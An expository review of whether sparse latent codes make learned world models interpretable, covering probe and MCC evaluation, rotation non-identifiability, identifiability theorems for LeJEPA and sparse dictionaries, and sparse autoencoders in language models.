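# Whether sparse latent codes make learned world models more interpretable

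## World models, latent codes and what would count as interpretable

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience to predict how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. Robots and game-playing programs plan by using the model to predict the outcomes of many candidate actions, then carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome. Many world models compress each observation into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent code, and predict how that list changes instead of predicting pixels. Nobody specifies what each number should represent, so the trained code may contain all the information needed for planning and still be meaningless to a person who looks at it.

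Many researchers hold that a latent code is easier to understand when it is sparse, which usually means that only some of its numbers are nonzero at a time. For example, *LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model with sparse codes and concludes that they lead to more interpretable dynamics. Whether that is right depends on what "sparse" and "interpretable" mean, and researchers use each word for several properties that don't always occur together.

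### An encoder and a predictor

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a small world model with about 15 million parameters. One of its test environments is OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick up a cube and place it at a target. The model receives the arm's commands and camera images of the scene, but no coordinates for the cube.

LeWM has two parts. The encoder turns the image $o_t$ at time $t$ into a latent code $z_t$ of 192 numbers. The predictor takes that code and the action $a_t$ and estimates the next code:

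$$z_t=\mathrm{enc}(o_t),\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{pred}(z_t,a_t).$$

Training pushes the estimate towards the encoder's code for the next image. To plan, the program encodes the current image and an image of the goal, samples 300 action sequences, and runs the predictor forward on each. It keeps the 30 sequences whose final predicted code is closest to the goal's code, samples new sequences around them, and repeats.

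A person describing the same scene would mention the cube's position, the gripper's height, or whether the gripper touches the cube. The environment's factors are variables like these, which a person could name. Whether the model is interpretable depends on how the 192 numbers relate to these factors.

Other world models differ internally but share this outline. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents a common software interface for several families, including the Dreamer models, which carry a recurrent memory, and IRIS, which turns images into tokens from a learned codebook. Each family has an encoding step and a transition step, so the same tools can read or overwrite the latent code in all of them.

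Such a model needs more than a prediction objective, because an encoder that gives every image the same code makes the predictor always right but leaves the code empty. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it in three main ways. The first is to reconstruct the image from the code, as DreamerV3 does. The second is to predict reward, the score the agent receives for doing its task, from the code. TD-MPC2 relies on this, and DreamerV3 also uses it. LeWM instead uses the third, which is to regularise the code. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that predicts the latent code of a future or hidden observation without reconstructing pixels. During training, LeWM projects the codes onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a bell curve, as a constant code's would.

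The choice of training objective affects what someone can hope to find in the codes. Reconstruction favours whatever takes up many pixels, while reward prediction lets the encoder drop anything that doesn't affect the score. LeWM's bell-curve penalty makes its codes dense, because a variable with a bell-shaped distribution is almost never exactly zero.

### Dense codes, sparse codes and their support

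A code of ten entries is enough to show the vocabulary. The numbers below are invented.

| Model and scene | Latent code | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, arm moving freely | (0.4, −1.2, 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.7, −0.8, 0.2, 1.1, −0.5) | all ten |
| Sparse model, arm moving freely | (0, 0, 1.3, 0, 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.9, 0) | 3, 6, 9 |
| Sparse model, a moment later | (0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.9, 0) | 3, 6, 9 |
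| Sparse model, gripper touching the cube | (0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0.9, 0) | 2, 6, 9 |

The support of a code is the set of its nonzero entries, and the magnitude of an entry is its size. The two sparse codes for the freely moving arm have the same support, entries 3, 6 and 9, but differ in two magnitudes. When the gripper touches the cube, entry 2 replaces entry 3 in the support. The active fraction is the share of entries that are nonzero, averaged over many inputs. Here it is 1.0 for the dense model and 0.3 for the sparse one.

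An entry counts as zero only if it is exactly zero, so a code full of tiny nonzero numbers is still dense. Sparse world models usually need a special step to produce exact zeros. LpWM, the model of Kuang and colleagues, replaces every negative number in the code with zero. Its active fraction, the fraction of entries that are nonzero, ranged from 0.28 to 0.63 across sizes and types of predictor, compared with 1.0 for LeWM, so a "sparse" code in a world model can have half of its entries active.

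### Where designers impose sparsity

LpWM limits which entries are active. An entry may be zero for one image and large for the next, and the nonzero entries can take any positive value.

A model can instead choose its code from a finite set. DreamerV2 does this by dividing the code into groups and setting exactly one entry in each group to one and the rest to zero. With the ten entries split into two groups of five, the active fraction is 0.2 for every input, and the support carries all the information because every active entry equals one. Discrete codes need not contain zeros, however. A model can also choose from a small codebook of dense vectors, whose entries are all nonzero.

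Sparsity can also apply to how a state changes over time. Variational Sparse Gating, which Kuang and colleagues discuss as a forerunner of their own method, uses on-off gates to decide which entries of a recurrent state to update at each step. In a state with ten entries, all ten might be nonzero in every frame while only two change from one frame to the next.

Finally, the dependencies between variables can be sparse. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of derivatives that records how much each observed variable changes when one latent variable changes. A zero means that the latent variable does not affect that observed variable. The method favours tables with many zeros but does not limit how many latent entries are active. In the paper's words, "a dense code can carry a very sparse dependency structure". A result about one of these forms of sparsity is therefore weak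 evidence about another.

### Four claims under one word

"Interpretable" also needs a testable definition. A researcher may claim that people can describe what a unit (a single entry of the code) responds to, for instance that it is active whenever the gripper is near the table. To test the claim, one person writes a description from some of the images, and another uses it to predict the unit's activity on images that neither has seen. Captioning the ten images that activate the unit most strongly does not test the claim, because it leaves out the cases in which the caption would fail.

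A narrower claim is that the unit matches one known factor. Testing this requires the true values of the factors, which usually come from a simulator. A unit that responds to "gripper low and cube on the left" is easy to describe but fails this test because it combines two factors. A factor can also be present without having its own unit. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a paper on recurrent world models, cites earlier work in which meaningful variables were spread over combinations of entries.

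Description and matching both rest on correlation. An intervention tests the next, causal claim, that changing a unit changes the model's prediction in the expected way. The researcher alters part of the latent code, runs the predictor, and compares the result with the prediction from the unaltered code. If a unit stands for the cube's height, raising its value should lift the predicted cube and leave the predicted arm where it was. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports interventions on IRIS and on a second world model, DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Shifting the hidden state along a direction associated with a game variable produced correlated changes in the predictions. This is evidence that the models use the information, but it is little evidence about what single units do, since such a direction generally combines many entries.

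In a world model, the effect of changing an internal representation should also last through later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (2026) observes that existing evaluations examine the model at one step or alter the environment from outside, but do not change a representation once and track this effect. Challagundla and colleagues' software includes an operation for replaying a recorded trajectory with chosen activations overwritten, but they demonstrate their tools end to end only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

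A feature can closely match one concept and still affect others when it is changed. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study two language models. SAEs are networks that rewrite a trained model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Most of the resulting features were sensitive to only one of the four concepts. The team then raised the feature that best matched each concept and compared the effect on that concept with the summed effects on all values of the other three. With a standard SAE on the smaller model, Pythia-70M, the average ratio was about 0.3, so the side effects together were roughly three times as large as the intended effect. Each side effect may be small, since the sum covers at least seven values, but the correlations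 had not revealed them.

The last claim is that the reading helps someone do a task. An engineer might use labelled units to find out why a plan failed, or an operator might spot a bad prediction before the robot arm moves. The direct test is to have people do the task with and without the labels. Zheng and colleagues run a related test with a program instead of people. They let the program use only a few latent variables and check whether it can still edit a scene, control an object or flag a physically implausible next state. Success on these tasks makes it more plausible that the reading would help people, but the test doesn't measure whether it does.

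### Why a good probe does not vouch for the units

The most common evidence in this field comes from probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known factor from the latent code while the world model stays frozen. A linear probe predicts the factor as a weighted sum of the code's entries plus a constant. Its score is often $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the prediction accounts for, or the correlation between predicted and true values. On OGBench-Cube, Maes and colleagues found that a linear probe on LeWM's code predicted the position of the arm's gripper with a correlation of 0.991. For the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was 0.124, and a nonlinear probe raised it only to 0.213, so the code evidently holds the position but has lost most of the rotation.

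Neither result concerns a single unit, because the probe may draw on all 192 entries at once. Two factors suffice to show the problem. Let $c$ be the cube's position and $g$ the gripper's, independent of each other and each with mean zero and variance one. One model stores them separately, as $u=c$ and $v=g$. Another stores

$$u=\frac{c+g}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{c-g}{\sqrt2}.$$

A linear probe on the second model recovers the cube exactly, since $c=(u+v)/\sqrt2$, and it recovers the gripper exactly too. Both models score $R^2=1$, but in the second, raising $u$ by one moves the cube and the gripper by 0.71 each. Zheng and colleagues give a household example in which a robot tries to slide a cup past a knife, and a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. They note that any invertible linear remixing of the code leaves $R^2$ unchanged, so the score cannot be used to distinguish separate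 units from mixed ones.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can. It pairs each factor with a different unit, takes the strength of the correlation in each pair, and reports the average for the best possible pairing. For $d$ factors $z_i$ and units $\hat z_j$,

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\rho\!\left(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The model with separate units scores 1 and the mixed one 0.71. With more factors the gap widens. Zheng and colleagues give $\sqrt{2\ln d/d}$ as the approximate score of a random mixture, which for 192 factors comes to 0.23, while the linear probe would still be perfect.

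MCC also has blind spots. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) identifies them using artificial codes whose relation to the factors is known.

- When factors are strongly correlated, mixed codes score close to 1. If the cube moves only when the gripper carries it, almost any mixture of the two positions tracks both.
- When samples are few, the search for the best pairing picks up chance correlations. A code of pure noise scored 0.83 when it had as many entries as there were factors and half as many as there were samples.
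- Missing factors go unnoticed, because the score averages only over the pairs it makes. A code that kept one factor out of ten scored 1.0.

$R^2$ catches the last fault, dropping to about 0.1 when the ten factors are independent, so the two measures are best read together.

A model may predict badly even if its code passes both. For one demonstration in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) used the true state of a simulated cart and pole as the code and added noise only to the transitions. The agent's reward fell, but probes stayed at $R^2=1$ because probes on encoded observations test the encoder, not the predictor.

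### What a fair test needs

The claim that sparse codes are more interpretable should be tested against a matched dense model, with the same data, encoder, predictor and tuning effort but no sparsity constraint. Kuang and colleagues set up their planning experiments this way, with the same encoder architecture and hyperparameter searches for both LpWM and LeWM. Testing whether a code's support shows contact with the cube would still be unfair to the dense model, because the support of a dense code always contains every entry and so can't reveal anything. A fairer comparison would use a binary version of the dense code, such as the signs of its entries.

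A test also needs a control that has learned nothing, because noise can score well. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random code next to every result. Mueller and colleagues compared their SAEs with a randomly initialised one and with the language model's raw activations. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained control probes on shuffled targets and expressed every error as a percentage of the control's error. The errors were 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. For world models, an untrained encoder is a harder control to beat than random numbers, because its output still contains a lot of information about the image even though its weights are random.

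Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary because two runs of the same training procedure can divide the factors among their units differently, and a unit that cleanly matches one factor in a single run may do so by chance. Mueller and colleagues used three seeds, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used four, and Zheng and colleagues used between five and twenty.

The researcher should also choose the measure before seeing the results. A code with hundreds of units has thousands of unit-factor pairs, and anyone who searches all of them will find a good match. Different measures can also give conflicting results. The SAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested scored well on whether each feature responds to only one concept, but poorly on whether each concept is captured by a single feature. Capturing a concept fully generally took about ten features. A researcher who chose between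 these scores after seeing the results could report the same SAEs as a success or a failure.

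## Why sparsity could separate factors, and when it would not

### The rotation problem

In the mixed code for the cube's position $c$ and the gripper's position $g$, the two entries were $(c+g)/\sqrt2$ and $(c-g)/\sqrt2$. Apart from the sign of one entry, that is the separate code turned by 45 degrees. A code of any length can be turned like this without making the world model worse. If $R$ is the rotation and the encoder outputs $w=Rz$ instead of $z$, the predictor

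$$\mathrm{pred}'(w,a)=R\,\mathrm{pred}(R^{\top}w,a)$$

turns the code back, predicts as before, and turns the result. Its errors are exactly as long as the old ones. Distances between codes stay the same too, so a planner that looks for the predicted code closest to the goal's code chooses the same actions. LeWM's bell-curve penalty also gives both versions the same score, because it treats all directions alike. Training therefore has no reason to prefer entries that each hold one factor. Since almost every rotation mixes all the factors, it would take luck to find such entries.

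Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that psychologists met this problem in the 1930s. Suppose an analyst summarises each student's answers to a long exam with two numbers, hoping that one measures linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability. Any rotation of the two numbers fits the answers equally well. Anderson and Rubin proved this in 1956 for factors with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Analysts still rotated their factors, because the results were often easier to interpret.

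### What LeJEPA training recovers

LeWM builds on LeJEPA, a training method that makes the codes of related images, such as consecutive video frames, similar while keeping the overall distribution of codes Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves an identifiability theorem for LeJEPA, which guarantees that training recovers the true factors up to a stated ambiguity.

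The theorem assumes a world whose state $z$ consists of $N$ independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. The next state is

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process turns each state into an image. Let $h(z)$ be the code that the encoder assigns to the image of state $z$. Training minimises the average of $\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2$ while keeping $h(z)$ standard Gaussian with $N$ entries. The lowest possible value is $2(1-\rho)N$, and a code reaches it only if

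$$h(z)=Qz$$

for some orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The proof splits each entry of the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. Between consecutive frames, the linear part has correlation $\rho$, the quadratic part $\rho^2$ and the cubic part $\rho^3$. For $\rho=0.9$, these are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part therefore makes consecutive codes less alike and raises the loss. A rotation replaces linear combinations of the factors with others that have the same correlation $\rho$, so it doesn't change the loss.

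In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, linear probes recovered the factors with $R^2$ above 0.999. As the previous section explained, rotating the code doesn't change that score. Klindt and colleagues proved that planning in the rotated code also gives the same actions and cost as planning with the true state, provided that the cost function doesn't change under rotation, as is true of distance to a goal.

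They also proved a converse, that among worlds with independent factors, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian factors guarantee that the best code is a linear function of the state. But the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, so, as Zheng and colleagues point out, no test of how the codes are distributed can detect a rotation. Such a test therefore cannot identify the axes that correspond to individual factors.

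Real recordings may not satisfy the theorem's assumption. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, with $\rho$ at 0.9 or higher, $R^2$ reached 0.95. When they used episodes recorded from a trained agent, a linear function of the true angles explained at most half of the variance in the code. The theorem also doesn't cover actions, which LeWM's predictor takes as input. So in practice a dense code may be distorted as well as rotated.

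### When a sparsity penalty finds the axes

A sparsity penalty changes the situation because its value depends on the axes. The usual penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. For two factors $a$ and $b$, the aligned code $(a,b)$ costs $|a|+|b|$. The code turned by 45 degrees costs

$$\frac{|a+b|}{\sqrt2}+\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\max(|a|,|b|).$$

The distribution of the factors determines which of the two has the lower penalty on average. In each row below, the factors are independent and share one distribution.

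| Distribution of each factor | Average cost, aligned | Average cost, rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Standard Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

In the top row, exactly one factor is active for 18% of inputs. For these inputs, the aligned code has a penalty of 1 and the rotated code 1.41, because the rotation spreads the active factor over two entries. The rotated code has the lower penalty only when both factors are active, at 1.41 against 2, which happens for 1% of inputs. For factors of this kind, the aligned code has the lower average penalty until each factor is active about 59% of the time.

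With Gaussian factors, the penalty is the same whether the code separates or mixes them, because a rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. With uniform factors, such as a position in a room, the penalty is lower for the mixture. The points at which $|u|+|v|$ has a given value form a diamond with its corners on the axes, while two uniform factors fill a square with its sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the square by 45 degrees aligns it with the diamond.

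Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, trained small linear networks with a sparsity penalty on mixtures of six uniform factors. The penalty did not separate the factors at any strength they tried. In another experiment, the data came from six categories, only one of which was present at a time, and the penalty did give the categories separate units.

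A penalty on activity helps separate factors that are themselves rarely active. In the cube task, contact between gripper and cube may be such a factor, but the gripper's height is not, because no particular height counts as "off". The cube's velocity would qualify, since the cube lies still until something moves it, but an encoder that sees one image at a time can't measure velocity.

The same reasoning explains the psychologists' success. Rohe and Zeng cite Maxwell's theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent factors that looks the same after every rotation. Any other distribution gives some information about the axes. Varimax, the most popular method for rotating factors, favors rotations that produce a few large values among many small ones. It works when the factors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their kurtosis exceeds 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of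 the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Rohe and Zeng proved that a factor equal to zero more than five-sixths of the time always has a kurtosis above 3. The factors in the top row of the table have a kurtosis of 10, compared with 3 for a Gaussian and 1.8 for a uniform factor. Uniform factors also give information about the axes, but because their kurtosis is below 3, a search for the *least* sparse rotation would find them.

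Factors that are only slightly heavy-tailed may take far more data to recover. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) derived a sample size that suffices for Varimax to recover the rotation. One term in it grows as $1/(\kappa-3)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, so halving the excess over 3 quadruples that term. It is unknown whether that many samples are necessary.

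LpWM's training pushes each entry of the code towards a Laplace distribution with negative values set to zero, which is heavy-tailed (its kurtosis is 13). But these results require the factors themselves to be heavy-tailed. Changing the code's distribution doesn't change how the cube's position is distributed, so it doesn't guarantee that any entry will match the position.

### When sparse codes are unique

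Sparsity can determine a code under certain conditions. In sparse dictionary learning, each data point is a vector $y=Ax$, where the columns of the matrix $A$ are fixed patterns (the dictionary) and $x$ is a code with at most $k$ nonzero entries out of $m$. Both $A$ and the codes are unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, gave conditions under which the data determine both, up to the order and scale of the code entries.

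One condition is that the dictionary must never map two different codes with at most $k$ nonzero entries to the same data point. Equivalently, every linearly dependent set of its columns must contain more than $2k$ columns. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set is called the dictionary's spark. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard. Checking the condition directly is therefore generally infeasible for large dictionaries.

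The other condition is that the codes must be varied enough. Having $k+1$ randomly drawn codes for every possible support of size $k$ is sufficient, which makes $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in total. For ten entries with three active, that is 480 data points. For 192 entries with ten active, it is about $1.6\times10^{17}$, although fewer may be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, though recovery becomes less exact as the noise grows.

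A rotation always meets the dictionary condition, because it never sends two different codes to the same point. Hillar and Sommer also proved that, when $k$ is smaller than the number of entries, the only invertible matrices that keep every $k$-sparse vector $k$-sparse are those that reorder and rescale the entries. So if at most $k$ factors were nonzero at once, and they occurred in sufficiently varied combinations, sparsity would undo the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined.

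The two theorems make conflicting assumptions. LeJEPA's theorem requires Gaussian factors, which are almost never exactly zero, while the dictionary theorem requires most factors to be exactly zero. In experiments where Klindt and colleagues varied the shape of the factors' distribution, linear recovery was best for Gaussian factors, but with LeJEPA's regulariser it remained good for a range of heavier-tailed distributions. A world with moderately sparse factors might therefore yield a nearly linear code that a sparsity criterion could rotate to align with the factors, although neither theorem guarantees this.

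### Non-negative codes

LpWM's codes are also non-negative, and non-negativity can separate factors in a different way. Whittington and colleagues studied codes that are linear in the factors plus a constant offset. They assumed independent factors with equal variances and equal, symmetric ranges, and they fixed the code's total variance to keep the code from shrinking to zero. Under these conditions, each unit in the non-negative codes with the lowest energy (the average sum of squared entries) responds to at most one factor.

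Requiring a code to be non-negative and low in energy can separate two factors, $c$ and $g$, that are each uniform between −1 and 1. To stay non-negative, the separate code needs an offset of 1 in each entry, giving $(c+1,\;g+1)$ and an energy of 2.67. In the mixed code, an entry such as $(c+g)/\sqrt2$ can fall to $-\sqrt2$, because both factors may reach their minimum together. Each entry then needs an offset of $\sqrt2$, which raises the energy to 4.67. The separate code therefore has lower energy, even though the sparsity penalty failed on these same factors. This separation does not depend on zeros in the code, which is dense because $c+1$ is zero only when the cube is at the edge of its range.

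The argument depends on which combinations of factor values occur in the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact condition under which the best code separates the factors, for linear codes that reproduce them without error. Roughly, the data must fill the corners of the factors' joint range. If two factors never reach their extremes together, a unit that mixes them needs a smaller offset, and mixing may become optimal. In one example, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Correlation disrupted separation less as long as the corners stayed filled, and nonlinear networks followed the same trend. Robot recordings could easily lack corners. If the gripper always stays near the cube, one is never at the far left while the other is at the far right, so a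 unit that encodes the difference between their positions needs only a small offset.

Nonlinear codes escape the theorem altogether, and they are the ones that world models use. In a corrected version of their paper, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four units, which hold the positive and negative parts of the two mixtures:

$$\left(\tfrac{c+g}{\sqrt2}\right)_+,\quad\left(\tfrac{c-g}{\sqrt2}\right)_+,\quad\left(\tfrac{-c-g}{\sqrt2}\right)_+,\quad\left(\tfrac{g-c}{\sqrt2}\right)_+,$$

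where $(t)_+$ means $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Every unit mixes both factors, yet the code is non-negative and two of its four entries are zero for almost every input. Its energy is 0.67, half that of the best linear code with the same constraint on the weights that read it out. The squares of the four entries always add up to $c^2+g^2$, whatever the rotation, so the corresponding code with separate factors has the same energy. The rotation problem has come back in a code that is both sparse and non-negative.

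The case for non-negativity in nonlinear networks therefore rests on experiments. Whittington and colleagues found that autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it, separated nonlinearly mixed factors only when trained with non-negativity and penalties on both activity and weights.

### Sparse codes can make dynamics linear

Kuang and colleagues argue that sparse codes are also useful in a world model because they can simplify the predictor's task. They start with the extreme case of a one-hot code, in which exactly one entry is 1 and all others are 0.

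The construction assumes an environment with state $x$ and deterministic dynamics $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)$. The state stays within a bounded region. For a fixed action, two states a distance $r$ apart are at most $Lr$ apart one time step later, for some constant $L$. The construction has four steps.

1. Divide the region into $N$ cells, each with a representative point $c_i$, so that every state lies within $\varepsilon$ of its cell's point.
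2. Give each cell one unit. The encoder turns a state in cell $i$ into the one-hot code $e_i$, and the decoder turns $e_i$ back into $c_i$.
3. For each action $a$, find the cell in which $f(c_i,a)$ lands, and record it as a single 1 in column $i$ of a matrix $P(a)$.
4. Predict the next code by $z_{t+1}=P(a_t)\,z_t$.

For each action, the prediction is exactly linear in the code, no matter how nonlinear the environment is. Replacing the true state with its cell's point introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$, which one step of the dynamics can increase to $L\varepsilon$. Rounding the result to the point of its new cell adds at most another $\varepsilon$, so the decoded prediction is off by at most $(L+1)\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps the bound becomes $\varepsilon(1+L+\dots+L^H)$. For five steps, this is $6\varepsilon$ when $L=1$ and $63\varepsilon$ when $L=2$.

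Greater accuracy requires more units. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives $10^2=100$ cells for a two-dimensional state and $10^6=1{,}000{,}000$ for a six-dimensional one. If every dimension runs from 0 to 1, the error $\varepsilon$ is about 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.12 in six, so the six-dimensional description is less accurate even with a million cells. Halving its error would take 64 million cells.

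The result shows that such a code exists, but not that training would find it. The construction is in effect a lookup table, and Kuang and colleagues relate it to a long-standing technique in control theory that replaces a continuous system with a finite set of symbols. The encoder handles the difficult step of assigning each state to a cell, and $P(a)$ can depend on the action in any way. The team treats the one-hot code as motivation for LpWM, in which many units are active at once, and tests experimentally whether simpler predictors then suffice.

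### Places and factors

The one-hot code is a place code, meaning that each unit stands for a region of state space. With two dimensions, one unit might mean "the cube is between 0.3 and 0.4 across the table and between 0.5 and 0.6 along it". In a factor code, one entry would give the cube's position across the table and another its position along the table, whatever the values of the other factors.

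The measures from the previous section distinguish the two. Suppose the cube is equally likely to be anywhere on the table and the code has $10\times10$ cells, with one unit per cell. A linear probe on all 100 units recovers each coordinate with $R^2=0.99$, losing only the position within a cell. But no single unit has a correlation above 0.16 with either coordinate, so the MCC is also 0.16. The units are still easy to describe in two dimensions. With six, each description has six conditions, and someone who wanted to know only the gripper's height would have to look up which of a million units was active.

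Place codes also appear in models of the brain. Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007), in *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, simulated an animal moving through a visual environment. The first stage of their model extracted slowly changing features and spread position and orientation over many units. Sparse coding then produced localised responses that were selective for the animal's place, head direction or view, depending on how it moved. Sparsity made single units easier to describe, but a unit that responds in one corner of a room still doesn't measure a coordinate.

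A compromise would be to divide each factor into intervals separately. Six factors with ten intervals each need only 60 units, six of which are active at a time, and each unit refers to one factor. However, the dynamics are generally not linear in this code. The cube's motion, for example, depends on whether the gripper is touching it, which depends on both positions together. A linear predictor can only add a contribution from the gripper's units to one from the cube's units, and no such sum equals 1 when the positions match and 0 otherwise. A linear prediction would need units for combinations of the two positions, and each of those would refer to more than one factor.

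## Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders in vision and language models

### From photographs to language models

Researchers tested whether sparsity makes single units interpretable long before anyone built a sparse world model. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on small patches of natural photographs. Their program learned a dictionary of patterns and represented each patch as a sum of a few of them. Most of the patterns were short edges, each with its own position and orientation, although edges were not built into the program. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) credits this work with explaining the responses of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Edges suit a sparse code because any particular edge is missing from most patches.

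Language models are a harder case. A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of activations, which its layers update in turn. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,304 entries. In networks like this, a single entry often responds to unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes this in CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space, where the same unit can respond to objects as different as cellphones and rulers.

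The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has entries by giving each feature a direction instead of an entry of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activation vector as

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j\ge 0$ is its strength. The number of features $m$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$, and most of the strengths are zero for any one input.

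An activation vector with two entries can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, projecting the vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves the correct feature. But if all three are active with equal strength, they cancel and the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only for features that are rarely active together. It also makes single entries hard to interpret, since all three features affect the first one.

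In the earlier example, a rotation could separate the positions of the cube and the gripper because the vector had two entries for two factors. When a vector with two entries represents three features, no rotation can give each feature its own entry. Separating them requires a longer code, which a sparse autoencoder provides.

### How a top-K autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations recorded from an already trained model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used a version that directly fixes how many latents (entries of the SAE's code) may be active. It processes an activation vector $x$ in four steps.

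1. Subtract a learned bias $b_{\text{pre}}$.
2. Multiply the result by an encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one score for each latent.
3. Keep the $K$ largest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by a decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and add the bias back.

In symbols,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}},$$

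and training adjusts the bias and both matrices to minimise the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of activations, and there are usually many more columns than $x$ has entries.

In an invented example, $x=(2.4,\,2.8)$, the bias is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, and there are four latents with $K=1$. Subtracting the bias leaves $(1.9,\,2.3)$. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder.

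| Latent | Direction | Score | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.90 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.30 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0 |

Decoding gives $2.98\times(0.6,\,0.8)+(0.5,\,0.5)\approx(2.29,\,2.88)$, with a squared error of 0.02. The value 2.98 and the identity of latent 3 are now enough to represent the original vector approximately. If latent 3 matches a concept, a person can interpret this code.

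Earlier SAEs set negative scores to zero and penalised the sum of the rest. That penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large, and researchers have to tune its strength to get the desired sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the $K$ highest scores avoids both problems and reconstructs better at the same sparsity. Large SAEs also tend to have many dead latents, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead. With better initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on reconstruction, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4's activations.

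Low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not make a code meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $K=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each point its own latent, which would be the lookup table from the previous section. Showing that the latents are interpretable therefore requires other measurements.

### Evidence that people can read the latents

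Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models for both steps of the description test from the first section. One model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly, and another uses the description to predict which other passages activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) found that SAE latents had higher explanation scores than the baselines. They still scored higher on randomly chosen passages alone, without the most strongly activating ones added, particularly in the early layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites two earlier papers as showing that such scores agree closely with human assessments.

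An explanation can still score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave too much weight to catching all the activations and too little to avoiding false positives. Adding random passages in which the latent is inactive helps only a little, since few of them contain "stop".

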